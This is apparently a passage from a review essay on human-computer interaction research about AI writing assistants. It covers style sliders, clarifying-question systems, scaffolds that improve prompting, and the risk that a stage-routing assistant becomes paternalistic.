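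The tool in *DimSteer* offers users choices of style. A language model writes 30 versions of a text, and the tool finds up to three directions in which the model's internal activity varies most between them. A second model names each direction, such as formality or urgency, and the user adjusts it with a slider. Sixteen people revised drafts with the sliders and with written prompts, using the same language model.

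| | Written prompts | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 5.7 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
| Mental demand (median, out of 7) | 5 | 2 |
| Success in their own view (median, out of 7) | 6 | 6 |
| Would rather use for their own writing | 8 people | 8 people |

All 16 participants agreed that the sliders covered things they wanted to adjust, and 15 disagreed that they would have thought to ask for the same changes. They had stated their intended changes before seeing the sliders, so this is stronger evidence than memory alone. One participant wanted a description of a storm to feel more uncomfortable but lacked the word for it, and liked a slider called "Dissonance", saying, "I couldn't think of how to describe it". Another was "a little confused as to what to ask" and used the sliders to find something to try.

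People who preferred prompts valued the freedom to say exactly what they wanted. The instructions discouraged prompting during the slider tasks, so the study can't show how well sliders and prompts would work together. It is unclear how much of the benefit came from analysing the model's internal activity. In a small follow-up, eight other people judged 81% of the style dimensions found this way useful, compared with 84% of those suggested by an ordinary chat model.

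*Let Me Clarify* (Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues, October 2026) had less success with questions. It studied "soft" attributes such as originality, which different readers would measure differently. Its system, AttriFy, has a language model generate ten ways to measure the attribute a user describes, then calculates how much they differ. If they differ widely, it asks a question. Otherwise, it proposes a small program that scores texts on the attribute. In a preliminary study with 62 people, the descriptions that people rated as softer had also received more varied interpretations, so this variation is a reasonable way to estimate how open a description is.

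Thirty-two people then used AttriFy and an ordinary chat version for 15 minutes each to define what mattered to them in student essays. They felt about equally able to clarify their intentions with both. Twelve would choose AttriFy for a similar task, 16 would choose the chat version, and four had no preference, although most people chose whichever they had used second. One participant said a question "made me carefully search within me". Another complained that AttriFy got stuck on whether stories should leave loose ends, which didn't interest them.

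In the conversation logs, AttriFy's estimate of softness rose after 46% of answers and fell after 48%, so it did not show steady progress. One participant started with "strong reasoning" and went on to specify empirical evidence from peer-reviewed sources, yet the estimate rose from 39 to 62 out of 100. Under the routing proposal, a system that judges the user's stage from their wording could similarly conclude that someone is getting less certain while they are making up their mind.

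Showing users options doesn't prevent anchoring either. The student who sees three arguments about cars may never think of a fourth. *The Boundaries of Automation* (2026), a theoretical paper, suggests that people who start with similar aims may end up with different aims after seeing different sequences of proposals.

### Better prompts, less effort and predictable tools

Jo and colleagues accept that teaching users to write better prompts often helps, but argue that people can't ask for the right help if they don't know what it is, and that training won't reach everybody. Jin, Peng and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this in *HelpCoach*. They trained 40 college students to ask a chatbot specific questions about web programming. Half of them also had a tool that flagged vague questions during the task and suggested what to specify. These students asked more specific questions, even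 before the tool gave feedback on them, and remembered more a week later. Every student had the training, so the study shows that help during the task added something, but it doesn't show that training is useless.

A larger experiment supports the objection more strongly. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026), 297 people wrote two professional briefs with an AI assistant. For the first brief, one group used controls that prompted them to specify their goals and divide up the task before the assistant wrote anything. Their briefs were better organised and easier to act on than the other group's. The advantage persisted in the second brief, when nobody had the controls, and the group's own prompts set out clearer goals. People can therefore learn to prompt better by using such an interface as they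 work, at least for the next task in the same session.

In the same experiment, people who used the controls found the work more demanding and the assistant less helpful, although they produced better briefs. A developer who relied on their ratings would probably remove the controls. Zheng and colleagues found that clarifying questions raised satisfaction, but people also accepted more faulty replies. Users can therefore underrate help that makes them think and overrate help that reassures them.

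Extra effort is not a benefit in itself. The sliders in *DimSteer* showed participants changes they wanted and made the work easier, because participants spent less time finding words. It seems sensible to save users the effort of phrasing a request but leave the deciding to them. Jo and colleagues accept that people differ in how much friction they will tolerate, and don't claim to know the right amount.

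Predictability is harder to preserve, because users may not know what a request will produce if an assistant sometimes writes a draft and sometimes offers arguments. Jo and colleagues answer that their system would show users their assessed stage and the reasons for the assessment, and that users of an ordinary assistant can't predict whether its draft will suit them. This only partly answers the objection, since people can plan around a tool that always writes a draft, even if some drafts are useless.

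Users could decide for themselves when and how AI helps. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026) let 16 people create AI helpers for a week, choosing what each helper did and when it could step in. To avoid losing their flow, participants often ignored the suggestions, which was easy to do. But they had to anticipate where they would need help, which is difficult in an unfamiliar task.

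### When the system misjudges the stage

A mistaken estimate can make an assistant paternalistic. Jo and colleagues point out that the same maths problem may come from a student who needs to learn the method or an engineer who only needs the answer. If the assistant treats the engineer as a student, it withholds help that a competent adult has requested. A student may also have a good reason to want the answer, such as checking finished work.

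One of the eleven test requests shows how easily this could happen. A beginner's program should add the numbers from 1 to 10 but prints 9. Jo and colleagues' ideal assistant would ask what output the user expected and explore the confusion before giving a solution. But the user had already said what the program was for, and only the background information shows that they are a child learning to code. Somebody who wanted to fix the program and move on would find this approach irritating.

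The designer sets λ in the formula and so decides how much the user's impatience counts. Jo and colleagues suggest that λ might vary between users, and an assistant could let users set it themselves. A button that says "just write it" would also make most mistakes about an essay easy to correct. Acting too early is riskier when an assistant can send emails or buy things, because the user may be unable to undo the action.

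People may also want the least help at the stage where Jo and colleagues want assistants to be most careful. One participant in Yoshida and colleagues' study appreciated suggestions about phrasing, but said that unrequested ideas for themes felt as if "my territory was invaded". Another did not want automatic help because "the thought process itself has value". Jo and colleagues want to protect that thought process, but even a well-chosen set of options would have interrupted these writers. A routing system would also need to be able to leave the user alone.
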